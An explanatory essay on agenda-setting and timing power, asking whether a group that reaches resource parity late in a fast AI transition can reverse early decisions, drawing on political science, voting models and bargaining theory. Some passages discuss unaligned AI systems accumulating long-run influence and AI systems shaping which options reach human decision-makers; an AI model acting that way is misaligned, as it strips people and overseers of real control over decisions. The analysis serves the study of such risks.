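# Agenda and timing power: can later wealth reverse decisions made early in a fast AI transition?

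## What agenda power and timing power are, and the claim about later wealth

Agenda power is control over which proposals come to a decision, in what order, and which never come up. Timing power is control over when people decide a question and when it stops being open. Money, votes and computing power can help someone gain either kind of power, but they are distinct from both. Political scientists and lawyers have studied both for decades, mostly in legislatures, city governments and public agencies. Writers on artificial intelligence came to the subject by asking whether a group with a given share of the world's resources can expect the same share of influence over later events.

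Suppose a thirty-member council decides who may connect large data centres to a country's electricity grid. A group of firms that is already building data centres drafts the rules, which grant twenty-year connections in order of application. The council votes only on changes that its grid committee proposes, and a change needs twenty votes. Three years later, a second group of firms has grown as rich as the first. It can buy the same chips, hire equally good lawyers and win over fifteen council members, leaving fifteen on the first group's side, but it cannot buy an application date from three years ago. When it asks for a fairer way of sharing out connections, it is five votes short even if the committee proposes the change.

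The firms that drafted the rules were the setter, the person or group that makes proposals others can only accept or reject. If no new proposal passes, the old rules stay in force. That outcome is the default, also called the status quo or the reversion point. Finality is how hard a decision is to reopen because of a deadline, a rule or a physical fact. Here it comes from the twenty-year terms, the cables in the ground and the supermajority rule. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority to change something, in this case two thirds of the votes. Parity is the moment when the late group holds as many resources as the early one, which happens in year three.

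Even if the threshold were lowered to a simple majority, the second group would have only fifteen of the sixteen votes it needs. When two equally strong groups disagree, each can block the other and the default stays in place, which favors whichever group prefers the default. That need not be the early group. If the rules had been set to lapse after three years unless the council renewed them, the same deadlock would have hurt the firms that wrote them.

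### Keeping a question off the table

In the early 1960s, American political scientists were arguing about how to find out who runs a city. Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and treated the people who got their proposals through as the most influential. *The Faces of Power Revisited*, by David Baldwin, recounts that these were different people in each area, which Dahl took as evidence that no single group ran the city.

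*Two Faces of Power* (Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, 1962) argues that anyone who studies only open decisions will miss half of the power there is. A person can also prevail by helping to sustain "values and rules of procedure" that keep an issue from being considered publicly. In one example, a citizens' commission in New Haven never initiated or vetoed anything the mayor proposed. Dahl read this as a sign of weakness, but Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the commission might equally have been so strong that the mayor proposed only what it would accept, which would have produced the same voting record.

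Baldwin calls the article enormously influential (it was the most cited in the *American Political Science Review* between 1945 and 2005), but he thinks later readers have been unfair to Dahl, who had written about agenda control as early as 1953. Baldwin reads the dispute as one about how to measure power, with little disagreement over whether agenda control exists. Agenda control is still hard to measure because, according to Bachrach and Baratz, its most successful use involves no identifiable decision on the issue that a researcher could count.

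A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, named the practice "nondecision-making", meaning limiting actual decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They also warned against confusing the instruments of power with power itself. In their example, an armed sentry orders strangers to halt. A trained soldier stops because he believes in obeying sentries, and would have stopped for an unarmed one. A saboteur runs for the gate and is killed, so the order failed. A man who wants to die but cannot kill himself walks on deliberately, using the sentry for his own purpose. The sentry has the same gun in all three cases, but he doesn't have the same power over each stranger. Parity likewise describes only the instruments, such as how much money or compute each side has, and doesn't settle who gets their way.

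Timing has had less attention. Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the costs and benefits arrive and therefore which private groups, citizens and officials receive them. *Deadlines In Administrative Law*, published online by the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2020, describes control over when an agency acts as a more basic way of steering it than the appointments, budgets and procedural requirements that scholars usually study. Timing power also has legitimate uses. Gersen and Posner defend timing rules as a way to keep legislators answerable to the public, and a deadline that can shut out a latecomer can also stop an agenda setter from stalling. A latecomer who is shut out loses a window of opportunity, a limited period in which people can easily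 make or change a decision. In the data-centre example, that window closed at about the time the first cables were installed.

### The argument from symmetry

The AI version of the question began as a worry about unaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend. If these systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, will people still have 99% of the influence in the long run, or could the systems' share grow much larger?

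Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* proves a relevant theorem about games in which each of n players chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The shares are nonnegative and add up to one, and some unknown fact about the world may affect them. The game is symmetric, which means that if players swap actions, they also swap shares. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1. Then, given the policies of everyone outside it, the coalition has a policy that yields it at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

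For k = 100, the proof splits the large coalition into 99 groups, each as big as the rival. Each group independently copies the rival's policy, including any randomness in it. All 100 groups are now the same size and play the same way, so by symmetry each expects the same share, which leaves the rival with one hundredth. The 99 groups do not have to coordinate with one another, which Taylor notes is helpful because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

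Parity is the case k = 2, where the late group has half the players. If it knows what the early group is doing, it can do the same and expect half. This is the most precise form of the optimistic view about later wealth.

The guarantee is rather weak. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of almost two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the total. In one small example, five players stake one coin each and name red or blue, and those who named the rarer colour split the five coins. Two allies agree to name different colours. If the other three all name the same colour, one of the allies takes everything. If two of the three copy the allies by naming different colours, the third has no partner, and whichever colour the third names becomes the more common one. The rarer colour then has one ally and one of the three, so each side gets two and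 a half coins. Three fifths of the players can therefore get at most half of the money.

Taylor raised a more serious difficulty herself. People can only copy a policy they know, and the right action in the real world depends on the actor's circumstances, such as their location. She therefore interprets an "action" in the model as a way of turning one's own situation into a plan for gathering resources, and says it is not obvious how to copy that from someone else. Timing makes the problem worse, because only one group can carry out a good plan like "apply for a grid connection before anybody else does." Games in which the order of moves matters lack the symmetry that the proof needs.

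### Strategy-stealing and the parliament with obscure rules

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) turns Taylor's result into a working assumption about AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, as with money and compute. Christiano requires flexibility because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, so a strategy that forced them to choose now would not be a good equivalent.

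The assumption is easy to believe for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI has a good way of making money, an aligned AI can use it too and pay the money into a different account. Christiano also considers strategies such as preferring to work with people who share one's values, which a group can copy only if its own values are at least as common. A majority can therefore copy a minority's strategy, but not the reverse.

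Christiano then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers the most important to be that people may fail to build aligned AI at all. Others could also arise between human groups. For example, a group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and the other 99% would gain nothing by making the same threat. A group with simple, explicit goals may also find it easier to act as one. Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on while looking for where it fails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more worried. In a talk about a future in which people have solved alignment and AI has made human labour obsolete, he treats failures of strategy-stealing as a serious threat in their own right, because values that favour growth and power might outcompete better ones.

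Christiano briefly describes the exception to strategy-stealing that matters most for agenda power. He writes that a parliament might have obscure rules that let someone favour one set of values through manoeuvres others cannot copy. Strategy-stealing may then work only at the level of whole groups, and only if they keep the option of setting up a different parliament that does not favour particular values. Even then, he finds it unclear whether it works.

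The grid council is a parliament of this kind. Its rules favour early applicants, and a late applicant cannot become an early one by using them skilfully. Christiano's remedy also depends on timing, because a group must have the option of another parliament when it needs one. Those who write the first rules can sometimes remove that option, for instance by making their council the only body with authority over the only grid. In a fast AI transition, a period in which AI compresses decades of technical and political change into a few years, many such options could disappear before the late group has the means to use them. If enough of them disappeared, the result would be lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

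Christiano replies to worries of this sort at the end of his post. He argues that a large coalition does not have to copy a minority that is doing something bad, because it "can simply stop" the minority. This is convincing against a rival with 1% of the resources, but much less so at parity, where neither side is a majority and the decision in question was made three years ago. At parity, the late group has enough votes to block a new proposal, but to undo an earlier decision it needs enough votes to pass something new. It may get those votes if it keeps growing well past parity, so this doesn't imply that resources stop mattering, only that an equal amount may be too little.

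Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux (2026) address agenda control directly in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND study. They describe collective choice in terms of decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle an outcome between them. People could lose their say in three ways: fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may gain decision-making power of their own, or AI systems may shape which alternatives reach the human decision-makers. Only the last is agenda power, and it can operate while people keep all their votes. The end state in their model is a single smallest coalition that is decisive for every choice. They want organisations to check in advance whether they could restore human decision-making, because the skills, institutions and political standing needed to reclaim it may be gone by the time they try. By contrast, *Thoughts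 on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the argument that people may lose influence to AI bit by bit, raises the possibility of dealing with such problems as they emerge.

### The claim, and three routes back

The claim tested here is that gaining equal resources later does not by itself give a group an equal say over what others have already decided. This is narrower than claiming that early decisions last forever or that latecomers always lose. It is wrong to the extent that groups that reach parity can usually recover what they lost through the early decision.

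They might recover it by reopening the decision. In the example, the second group would need the committee to put forward a proposal and would then need five more votes. If it pays the first group for those votes, it gets its connections but gives up some of the wealth that had made it an equal. The first group got its connections by being there when the rules were written.

Compensation leaves the decision in place and makes up for it in some other way. For example, firms with connections could make a yearly payment to firms without them. The difficulty is a commitment problem, where others can't rely on a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. The first group might well offer such payments while it still needs support for its rules, but it has less reason to keep paying once it has its twenty-year connections.

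Or the late group can leave and build a rival institution, as with Christiano's second parliament. The second group of firms could build its own power stations, or move to a country with a different council. How much this helps depends on whether the thing at stake exists in more than one place, and on whether customers and suppliers would follow.

A case counts against the claim if a group at rough parity in resources got back most of what it had lost by any of these routes, without giving up much. A case supports the claim only if the old rules survived and the late group wanted them changed, since many old rules survive because nobody minds them.

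Formal models can show which rules favour the early group, and by how much, if everyone pursues their own interest. Experiments can test whether people or AI agents behave that way when the experimenter changes only one rule. Records from legislatures and referendums involve real stakes, but they mostly cover questions that reached a vote, a limitation Bachrach and Baratz criticized. Historical cases can follow a whole sequence from the first rules to parity and beyond, but there are few of them, and many other things were happening in each. The record of AI policy since 2023 is the most directly relevant but covers the shortest time. Arguments about the speed of AI change bear on how much time will pass between the early decision and parity, and so on how much the early group can settle before then.

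## Models of agenda control: what the proposer can get

In the grid example, the council could vote only on changes that its committee proposed. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have worked out how much such a right is worth. Most of their models leave out differences in wealth and include only a setter, a default and voters who want different things. The setter's gains in these models therefore come from the right to propose, not from having more resources.

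### One proposal, take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled local referendums on public spending. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest budget that voters will approve and proposes a single figure. If voters reject it, the law prescribes a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget.

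Suppose the median voter wants to spend $100 million, with as many voters wanting more as wanting less. Every voter prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to their own favourite. If the default is $40 million, the setter can pass $160 million. The median voter is $60 million away from both figures and, by assumption, votes yes when indifferent. Everyone who wants more than $100 million also votes yes, because $160 million is closer to their favourite than $40 million is, and together with the median voter they form a majority. A proposal of $161 million would fail.

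With a default of 90, the same setter facing the same voters can pass only 110. In general, if the median voter prefers a budget of m and the default d is lower, the setter gets 2m − d, so every million taken off the default adds a million to the approved budget. With a default of 120, the setter proposes nothing, because voters would reject anything higher and the setter doesn't want anything lower. If anyone could propose a rival budget, 100 would win in all three cases.

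This arithmetic assumes that voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has one favourite budget and likes others less the further they are from it on either side. They still prove that when the default is below the median voter's favourite, lowering it never reduces the approved budget, because any voter who would accept a large budget over a middling one would also accept it over a small one.

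In one example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and voters must approve the cost. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement they will accept. If it is bad enough, they approve a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one, because the ballot offers no cheaper option. The default can also be set decades before the vote. In Oregon in the 1970s, the amount a school district could levy without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916. In the model, low spending in 1916 helps the district's superintendent get a larger budget sixty years later.

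If a new setter who wants to spend nothing takes over when the budget is 160, the setter proposes 40. The median voter is again 60 away from both figures, so the proposal passes and one vote completely reverses the earlier decision. The voters and their wealth have not changed, and the budget falls by 120 because someone else made the proposal.

The new setter can't get the budget below 40, and if its predecessor had only reached 110, it couldn't get below 90. A more extreme early decision therefore lets a hostile successor push the budget further the other way. An early setter who expected to lose the post would do better to pass a budget of 100, the only one that no later setter could raise or lower.

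The outcome is different if the late group gets rich while the first setter keeps the post. Suppose the group spends heavily on persuasion and brings the median voter's favourite down from 100 to 80. A majority would now vote for 80, but the budget stays at 160 because the setter never puts 80 to a vote. This is the simplest form of what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making. The late group's money helps only if it can buy the post or force a vote on its own proposal.

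In 1976 Congress was considering a bill to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years, which was supposed to eliminate the wasteful ones. Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could strengthen the agencies instead. An agency that controls the proposal benefits from a default of zero, because it can threaten legislators with the loss of a programme that most of them want to keep. Letting the grid rules lapse could have the same effect. If the firms that wrote the rules still controlled the proposals at that point, and most council members dreaded having no rules, the firms could ask for more.

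### Majorities that go in circles

When a council is choosing a single number, the setter's power comes much more from leaving popular options off the ballot than from choosing the order of votes. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, explains that if the agenda includes an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, voters who think ahead will choose it in any sequence of paired votes. When the council decides several issues at once, there is usually no such option.

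*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters, an agenda setter who has no vote, and four policies, w, x, y and z.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Two of the three voters prefer y to z, two prefer x to y, and two prefer w to x. All three prefer z to w, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

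Let z be the default, and let voters choose the better of the two policies in front of them each time. The setter proposes y, then x, then w, and each passes. The setter has moved policy from its least favourite option to its favourite in three majority votes, and every voter is worse off than at the start.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that circles like this are normal. When policies differ in at least two ways, such as how much to spend and where, there is almost never an unbeatable policy. Without one, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, however extreme. This proof assumed that voters judge a policy by its distance from their favourite. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to nearly all preferences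 that economists use, and pointed out that an agenda can lead to a policy worse for everybody than some available alternative.

This would make a setter all-powerful, but *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the conditions it depends on. The setter must know everybody's preferences and be free to propose as many alternatives as it likes. Voters must act on even tiny differences between policies, and they must not look ahead or collude.

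The default must also enter the voting first. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts it last, which protects people who like the default, because whatever survives the earlier votes must then beat it. Under that order, the setter can get no more than its favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the default, which it could have got with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

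Feld and colleagues also show that when voters are nearly balanced around one point, a setter can move policy toward the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it. They locate the centre with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' favourite policies on either side. The yolk is small when voters are nearly balanced, and moving policy away from the centre then takes a very long agenda, or one that swings wildly from side to side. A late group that gained control of the agenda would therefore find it easier to bring policy back from an extreme early decision than the early group found it to move policy there, at least if voters choose the option they prefer in each vote without planning ahead.

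### Voters who look ahead

Experienced legislators decide each vote by considering where the whole sequence of votes will end. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), Shepsle and Weingast concluded that when voters do this, how people construct an agenda limits what majority rule can produce. In 1984 they published an exact limit for an agenda setter who must announce the full list of proposals before voting starts.

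The limit depends on a relation called covering. Policy a covers policy b if a majority prefers a to b and every policy that beats a also beats b. A setter with a fixed agenda can reach only policies that the default doesn't cover. In the four-policy example, a majority prefers z to w, and the only policy that beats z, which is y, also beats w. So z covers w, and the setter can't get w when z is the default.

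The setter can get x by announcing that it will propose x first and y second. A majority prefers z to x, but voters know that if they reject x, the next vote will be between y and z, and y will win. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they accept x. The setter gets its second choice instead of its last. In general, the limit can be tight, and for about forty years it supported the view that far-sighted voters can constrain a setter.

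Ali and colleagues overturned this by dropping the assumption that the setter must announce its proposals in advance. In many legislatures, the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Their model has a known number of rounds. In each round, the setter proposes a policy, and the voters choose between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. The setter gains flexibility but can no longer commit to a later proposal, so it isn't obvious that it is better off.

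Backward induction, which means working backwards from the last round, gives the outcome when there are three rounds and z starts as the default. In the last round, the setter proposes its favourite among the policies that beat the current default. Only y beats z, so if the default is z, the setter gets y. Only x beats y, so if the default is y, it gets x. Both w and z beat x, and the setter prefers w, so if the default is x, it gets w.

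With two rounds left and z as the default, the setter proposes y. If y passes, the last round will turn it into x, and if it fails, the last round will turn z into y. The voters are therefore choosing between x and y as final outcomes. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x, so they pass the proposal and the two rounds end in x. If the default is y instead, the setter proposes x. Passing x leads to w, and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so they pass x and the two rounds end in w.

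In the first round, the setter proposes y. If y passes, two rounds remain starting from y, and the result is w. If y fails, two rounds remain starting from z, and the result is x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y. They then vote for x in the next round and w in the last. In each round, they are in effect choosing between w and x as the final result.

The same path from z to y to x to w worked on short-sighted voters. These voters foresee every step, yet they still end up with w, which all three like less than the default, z. They would be better off refusing every proposal, but if z were still in place in the last round, the setter would propose y, and voters 2 and 3 would accept it. Voter 1, who likes y least, has no reason to trust a pact to refuse, because the others would break it. The setter only has to wait for this commitment problem among the voters to arise. Ali and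 colleagues leave open how much voters could recover by forming stable blocs.

### When the setter gets everything

In their general theorem, Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Suppose the number of policies is finite, nobody is indifferent between any two, and the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one (three rounds for four policies, for example). Then the setter gets its favourite in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default, if and only if the decision is manipulable. An equilibrium here means that neither the setter nor any voter could do better by acting differently at any stage.

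A small change to the example shows why the condition matters. Suppose majorities now prefer x to both w and z, and prefer w to y. Then no policy is better than x for both the setter and a majority. In the last round, with z as the default, the setter would propose x. Voters know this, so they have no reason to accept w earlier, and the setter gets x however many rounds there are.

The setter could do better by committing to propose w first and y second, because voters would then accept w to avoid y. But in the second round it would rather propose x, and voters know that. The fixed agenda limited the setter in the original example but would have helped it here.

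Manipulability fails when there is only one number to decide. In the spending model, a setter who wants a large budget can't improve on 160 once it has passed, so further rounds don't help. With two issues, the condition fails whenever the setter's favourite lies outside the range of the voters' favourites. With three or more issues, and voters who judge policies by their distance from their own favourites, it holds for almost every combination of preferences.

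The proof is geometric. With three issues, at any policy other than the setter's favourite, the small changes that leave the setter almost indifferent form a plane. Voters almost never balance one another in every direction across a plane, so some majority almost always wants to move in one of those directions. A small step that way barely affects the setter, so the setter proposes it with a slight tilt toward its own favourite. If the tilt is slight enough, both the majority and the setter gain. With only two issues, the changes form a line, which can have a middle position from which no majority wants to move in either direction. The setter can get no further from that position.

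The setter can reach its favourite outcome, or get as close to it as it likes, even when the voters' favourites lie close together, with the default in the middle of them and the setter's favourite far away. The setter also has a reason to bundle issues, because adding a third issue to a two-issue decision can give it what it wants on all three, even if everyone considers the third one settled.

Ali and colleagues prove that a finite number of rounds is enough for decisions of this kind, but the number depends on how much the setter and a majority can both gain at each step, and it may be large. Feld and colleagues' practical objection to long agendas therefore still has some force.

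Side payments remove most of that objection. Suppose three voters hold 20 dollars each, the setter has nothing, and a majority can reassign the money. With one round, the setter can take one voter's 20 dollars, because the other two lose nothing by agreeing. With two rounds, the setter can take two voters' money, and with three rounds, everything. This works even though the voters look ahead. When the first of three proposals comes up, they know that rejecting it leaves two rounds, in which two of them will lose everything. Those two have nothing to lose by voting yes, so a token gain wins their votes.

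For n voters and a rule that requires q votes, with q less than n, the setter needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. Any threshold up to two thirds therefore takes three rounds. A supermajority rule slows the setter down, but only a veto stops it, because the setter can't take a share from someone whose consent it needs. Ali and colleagues show that adding transferable money to any decision gives the setter this power, and that in equilibrium the setter doesn't have to pay anybody. If the decision concerns public projects, the setter passes all of them, including those that cost more than they are worth, and the voters pay for them.

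In these models, wealth that a council can redistribute doesn't protect its owner and gives the setter more to take. Such wealth becomes dangerous to the early group if the late group gains control of the proposals. For the grid council, the formula gives three rounds, but it applies only if the setter can play the members off against one another. Eleven members who always vote together can stop any change, and the first group of firms has fifteen on its side. The old rules stand if those fifteen are loyal, but a late group that controlled the committee could divide them if each pursues their own interests.

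### Deadlines and reconsideration

The models so far assume that the setter knows what every voter wants, that nobody else can make proposals, and that everyone knows which round is the last. Of these three assumptions, the setter loses the most when the third is dropped and the last round is no longer fixed.

Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, consider three players who must divide six dollars by majority vote. The first player is the setter, who makes the proposal and also votes. The default gives the players 1, 2 and 3 dollars, and they vote against a proposal only if it makes them worse off. If they vote only once, the setter proposes 4, 2 and 0. The second player loses nothing by agreeing, and the setter doesn't need the third player's vote.

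Suppose instead that the setter can almost always make another proposal. If the second player accepted 4, 2 and 0, the setter would then propose 6, 0 and 0, and the third player, who already has nothing, would let it pass. The second player can therefore keep 2 dollars only by making sure that the third also has 2. The result is an equal split, and the setter gets 2 dollars instead of the 4 it would get from a single vote. In a similar example with five players and ten dollars, the possibility of reconsideration cuts the setter's share from 7 to 4. The players protect each other out of self-interest, because a player with nothing to lose would be cheap for the setter to win over in the next vote.

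But Diermeier and Fong also find equilibria in which the setter varies its proposals at random and ends up with almost everything. These equilibria disappear if the legislature must first vote on whether to discuss a policy, so the voters' protection may depend on having some say over the agenda.

Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, study bargaining that ends only when the proposers can't or won't amend the default any further. Ali and colleagues apply this rule to the four-policy example. If w is the default, the setter keeps it. If x is the default, the setter proposes w and the voters accept. If y is the default, nothing else passes, because voters know that x would soon become w, and a majority prefers y to w. The best the setter can get starting from z is therefore y. The setter would like to stop at x, and voters would accept x if they could be sure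 it was final, but the setter can't promise to stop there.

The table shows what the setter gets in the examples of Ali and colleagues and of Diermeier and Fong. With exactly two rounds and the same voting rule, the setter in the six-dollar game takes everything. If the players rejected the first proposal, the last round would divide the six dollars 4, 2 and 0, so the third player expects nothing either way and doesn't object.

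| Starting default | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | No fixed last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy z | y | x | w | y |
| Policy y | x | w | w | y |
| Six dollars, split 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Ali and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the number of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two. Adding rounds never hurts the setter as long as there is a last one, but the setter never does better with no last round than with a single round. A deadline lets the setter make a final offer that it can't revise, which it can't do on its own. Diermeier and Fong, in the published version of their paper, likewise conclude that the setter would prefer to limit its own ability to reconsider, and that the possibility of reconsideration makes policy more efficient.

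A setter therefore has a motive to create deadlines. Ali and colleagues suggest that it could provoke a crisis, or tie its proposal to something that already has a deadline, such as raising the debt ceiling. In almost any decision about dividing money, under rules requiring up to two thirds of the votes, the setter gets everything even if the deadline becomes known only when three rounds remain. If every round might be the last but none is certain to be, the results for open-ended bargaining are the better guide.

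How long this power lasts depends on the period for which the deadline makes a decision final. Ali and colleagues treat the legislature as choosing a policy for a particular date, such as the budget for one fiscal year. The setter may dictate that budget, but bargaining over the next one starts afresh, possibly with a different setter. Congress can also change a future policy before its date arrives. For example, the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to end in 2010, but Congress extended them to 2012 before they expired. A twenty-year grid connection is different because one deadline settles all twenty years. The early group gains most from a deadline if it settles the decision for the period in which the late group catches up.

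### Uncertain votes and changing proposers

A setter who doesn't know exactly what voters want has to be more careful. In the spending model, a proposal of 160 passes and one of 161 fails, which leaves the budget at 40. A setter whose estimate of that limit might be off by five would do better to ask for less than 160. Romer and Rosenthal (1979) went on to study uncertain turnout and series of elections in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*. Feld and colleagues add that voters may refuse to support a proposal they barely prefer to the default, which would weaken the setter further. The long chains of small improvements in the theory of Ali and colleagues look especially vulnerable to such refusals.

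When several people take turns to propose, the deadline helps whoever goes last. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo model a series of people who each make a proposal. The group votes on each proposal immediately, and one that passes replaces the one that passed before it. In decisions about dividing benefits, the last proposer is effectively a dictator as long as enough people have a chance to propose, so the final proposal is worth as much as control of the whole agenda. They confirmed this for spending on local projects in a 2006 article.

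This result is encouraging for a late group, which might need only the last turn. But Anesi and Seidmann show that in open-ended bargaining, the last proposer's wishes decide the outcome only in some settings, and a player may even be better off without the chance to propose.

The outcome also depends on who assigns the right to propose. Romer and Rosenthal expected groups that wanted less spending to put resources into breaking the setter's monopoly. They asked whether competition for the post would bring the budget back to the median voter's preferred level, but left the question open. Joining that competition is the most direct way for a rich late group to use its money to affect the outcome, unless the early group has already settled who may propose and until when.

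The advantage of going last also depends on whether a later vote can replace an earlier one. Ali and colleagues cite a 2019 model of dividing money in which the first accepted proposal is final. In that model, the first proposer takes everything if the players can partly predict who will have bargaining power in the next round.

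## Models of moving first, moving last and committing

Timing can also matter without a vote or a committee. Two firms with the same costs and customers can earn very different profits because one acts first. In models of this kind, both sides start with equal means, so whatever the first mover gains comes from timing alone.

### Committing first

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the standard example in 1934. Two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. If it made 3 or 5 units while its rival made 4, it would earn 15.

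Now suppose one firm, the leader, chooses first and the other, the follower, sees its choice. If the leader makes x units, the follower's best reply is to make (12 − x)/2, and the price is then also (12 − x)/2. The leader therefore earns x(12 − x)/2, which is highest when x is 6. The follower makes 3 units and the price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. The lecture notes *Algorithmic game theory* (2025) give the general solution, in which the leader always makes twice as much as the follower. The leader can't do worse than in simultaneous play, because it could always make 4 units and the follower would reply with 4. Montagnana sets this result as an exercise in *Oligopoly Notes*.

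The follower could copy the leader and make 6 units, but the price would then be zero and neither firm would earn anything.

The leader gains only because it can't change its output later. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would like to cut its own output to 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. A follower who expected that cut would make more than 3, and if both firms could keep adjusting, they would end up back at 4 units each. The follower also has to see the commitment. If the leader secretly committed to 6 units while the follower expected it to make 4 and so made 4 itself, the leader would earn only 12.

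A looser commitment is worth less to the leader. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies leaders who can promise only to stay within some range. If the possible ranges divide up the leader's options without overlapping, the leader earns between what it would earn with no commitment and with full commitment. In von Stackelberg's example, a leader that can bind itself only to making at least 5 units will make exactly 5. The follower makes 3.5, and the leader earns 17.5.

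Growth can also make an early commitment irrelevant. Suppose demand rises until the price is 24 minus total output, and the firms can add capacity but not remove it. If they now expand at the same time, each ends up with 8 units and earns 64, and the leader's original 6 units make no difference. A late group may catch up in this way if people can build more of whatever is at stake, but this is less likely if the early group took something that growth doesn't create more of, such as the first place in a queue.

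### When the follower can't see clearly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the leader loses its whole advantage if there is even a slight chance that the follower misreads its move. Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's output that is wrong 1% of the time. If the leader is certain to make 6 units, the follower knows this without the report and makes 3 units regardless, because any reported number other than 6 must be a mistake. But if the follower won't react, the leader does better making 4.5 units, so it won't make 6. The only outputs consistent with this reasoning are 4 units each, the same as if the firms had moved at the same time.

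Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this holds only if neither side randomizes. They showed that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium with some randomness in which the leader keeps nearly all of its gain. Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) gives a version with two possible outputs. With perfect observation, the leader earns 4.80 marks by choosing the high output and 3.20 by choosing the low one. If reports of the leader's output are wrong 10% of the time, one equilibrium has the leader choosing the high output nine times in ten. The follower acts on every report of high output but on only five in eight reports of low output. The leader then expects 4.60 marks, so it loses an eighth of its advantage to the noise.

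Huck and Müller had economics students in Berlin play this game for five rounds, with a new opponent each time. When 10% of reports were wrong, 7 of the 20 leaders chose the high output in the first round, roughly as Bagwell's argument suggests, but 14 did so in the fifth. When 1% were wrong, the number rose from 13 to 19. The followers mostly believed the reports, and the leaders learned to rely on this. These were small groups playing for small sums, but the result makes it hard to believe that a small rate of error in the reports would remove the disadvantage of moving late.

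A similar problem arises when the follower has to pay to find out what the leader did. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small cost can reduce the value of commitment to zero in many standard games, though commitment regains value when players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse 2024) finds an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value when the follower can choose how precise an observation to pay for. The early group's safest course is to make a commitment that others can see without investigating, which is easier with cables in the ground than with an internal plan.

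### Taking turns to make offers

Many decisions end in negotiation, where the other side can make a counteroffer. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models two parties who divide something worth 1 by taking turns to propose a split until one of them accepts. Each round of delay reduces a payoff's value to d times what it was, where d is between 0 and 1.

When both parties have the same d, each faces the same situation when proposing, so each would keep the same share, x. A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore offers dx and keeps 1 − dx. Since this must equal x, the first proposer's share is 1/(1 + d). When d is 0, refusal leaves nothing of value, so the proposer takes everything, like a setter with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. As d approaches 1, the share approaches one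 half.

If the parties value waiting differently, the first proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is its own value of d and d₂ is the other party's.

| First proposer's d | Other party's d | First proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

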